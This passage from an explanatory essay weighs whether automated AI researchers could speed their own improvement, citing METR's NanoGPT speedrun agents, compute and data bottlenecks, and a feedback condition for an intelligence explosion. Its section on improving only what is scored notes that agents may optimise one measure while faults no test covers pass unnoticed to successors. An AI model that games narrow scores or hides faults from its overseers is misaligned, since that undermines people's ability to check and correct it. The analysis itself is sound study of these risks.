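METR found a similar pattern when it had six AI models try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun's program, starting from a record set in March 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

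The advances the agents couldn't reach did not necessarily require mechanistic insight, though. Cunningham and Shetty's examples of deep human contributions to the speedrun are Muon; connections between layers, borrowed from 2015 image networks; and a new attention mechanism that interleaves pairs of heads. They attribute these to theory, ideas from other fields and new designs. If growing complexity made insight into weights more necessary, cases where such insight helped should be more common among recent large models, but the clearest case is still the 2013 change to AlexNet's filters. Later gains may require such insight, but the record shows no sign that this has begun.

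### Compute for experiments

An agent with plenty of ideas still needs chips to test them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Some of the most valuable tests need the most compute. Because the largest gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make such improvements harder to discover as well as to use. Results from small tests can also be too favourable. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Josephson infers that the pace of self-improvement will depend mainly on how easily AI systems can find changes whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute.

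Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, sees several ways around this. Very capable automated researchers might recognize ideas that will scale well despite poor results in small tests, or find a great many changes that help at any scale. In Josephson's small model, three changes that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5. Better data and better tasks for reinforcement learning may also depend less on scale. Ho suspects that such improvements are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, and he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. Even so, he gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

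Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues give another reason to doubt the bottleneck. Researchers may have discovered methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If their compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence could make rapid progress at fixed compute either less or more likely. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 months when compute was allowed to grow. Past progress is therefore weaker evidence that an AI could improve quickly on a fixed number of chips. But larger compute budgets also make it possible to test ideas that couldn't usefully be tested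 before, and future budgets may open up more such ideas than past ones did. Larger budgets also make good ideas easier to recognize. For example, at 2026 budgets, even a badly built transformer would clearly outperform an LSTM.

A shortage of compute would slow all researchers, whether or not they understood trained weights, but it would make any knowledge that saves experiments more valuable. If tracing a failure to particular attention heads could replace a month of test runs, an automated researcher that couldn't do this would fall behind one that could. A lack of understanding might therefore slow progress a lot without stopping it.

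### Does progress need another transformer?

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in their reconstruction to the transformer, and suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. Agents have so far mostly combined known techniques. If most of the remaining gains require rare inventions, thousands of agent experiments might achieve little.

This is a good reason to doubt the second premise, but not the first, because the transformer did not come from studying trained weights. It also combined existing parts. Translation systems already used attention alongside LSTMs, and residual connections and normalization were known. Its inventors' achievement was to see that a network could do without the LSTM. It is not yet clear whether agents can make choices of that kind, and their record so far gives little reason for confidence.

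Automated researchers could still gain a lot without a new architecture, however. In their experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from recipes. They also relay a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, that many past improvements in pretraining data look like the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results.

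Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen after AI matched human researchers. Until now, developers have improved data mostly by drawing on what people already know, for instance by filtering web pages or paying experts to demonstrate tasks. To go beyond the best human work, AI would have to produce better examples than any that exist. A technique that an AI had just invented would also lack the millions of tutorials, posts and programs from which current models learned about the transformer, so the next model might use it less skilfully than it would use the transformer.

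The essay predicts that these problems would slow progress, probably by less than a factor of two. It argues that progress could still accelerate, because each new step would face roughly the same handicap. That assumption is plausible for the missing literature, which AI could write. It is less certain for data quality, since examples might become harder to produce and check with each step above human level.

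### Improving only what is scored

Lambert also points out that a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. He thinks agents will do well at improving a single measure but struggle to balance many. In his view, over 90% of the challenge of post-training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model's other skills.

Human researchers have the same problem, as they did with FineWeb-Edu and random rewards. In both cases, more tests exposed the weakness, and agents can run more tests too. Understanding a model's mechanisms could be especially useful for finding faults that no test covers, which might otherwise pass unnoticed from one generation to the next.

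An AI system could still become better at research while such faults remained. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue, and they are relatively easy to score. Agents might therefore make their successors much better at improving training programs but only slightly better at other work.

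Uneven progress could hold back the research as well. Suppose training involves two necessary processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. The overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each start out using half the compute, making the second 100 times as efficient cuts total compute use to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further gains then depend on the first process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. They expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to test, such as making finished models run faster, than with designing architectures.

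### The missing failures

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Published papers usually leave out the failures, which makes trial and error look like less work than it is.

The record also doesn't show how often each method succeeds. Suppose researchers tested 10,000 changes without mechanistic insight and 3% worked, then tested 50 changes based on such insight and 20% worked. The literature would contain 300 successes of the first kind and 10 of the second, even though changes based on insight were almost seven times as likely to work. The small number of gains from mechanistic insight therefore shows that people could make progress without it, which is all the argument requires,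 but not that they were right to use it so little. For an automated researcher, the difference in reliability would matter most when each trial was expensive.

### How strong is the feedback?

If automated researchers can improve their successors, the next question is whether each improvement makes the following one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating without any additional people or chips:

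(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The team assumes that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the team assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Mechanistic insight would help meet this condition only if it made research more productive.

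The team roughly estimates the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

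The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate. Forethought's essay on data raises the possibility that algorithmic progress would be only half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve the return and raise the threshold to about 30%. The essay concedes that such a slowdown could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

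Two of the paper's nine authors write in a 2026 note for METR that they do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
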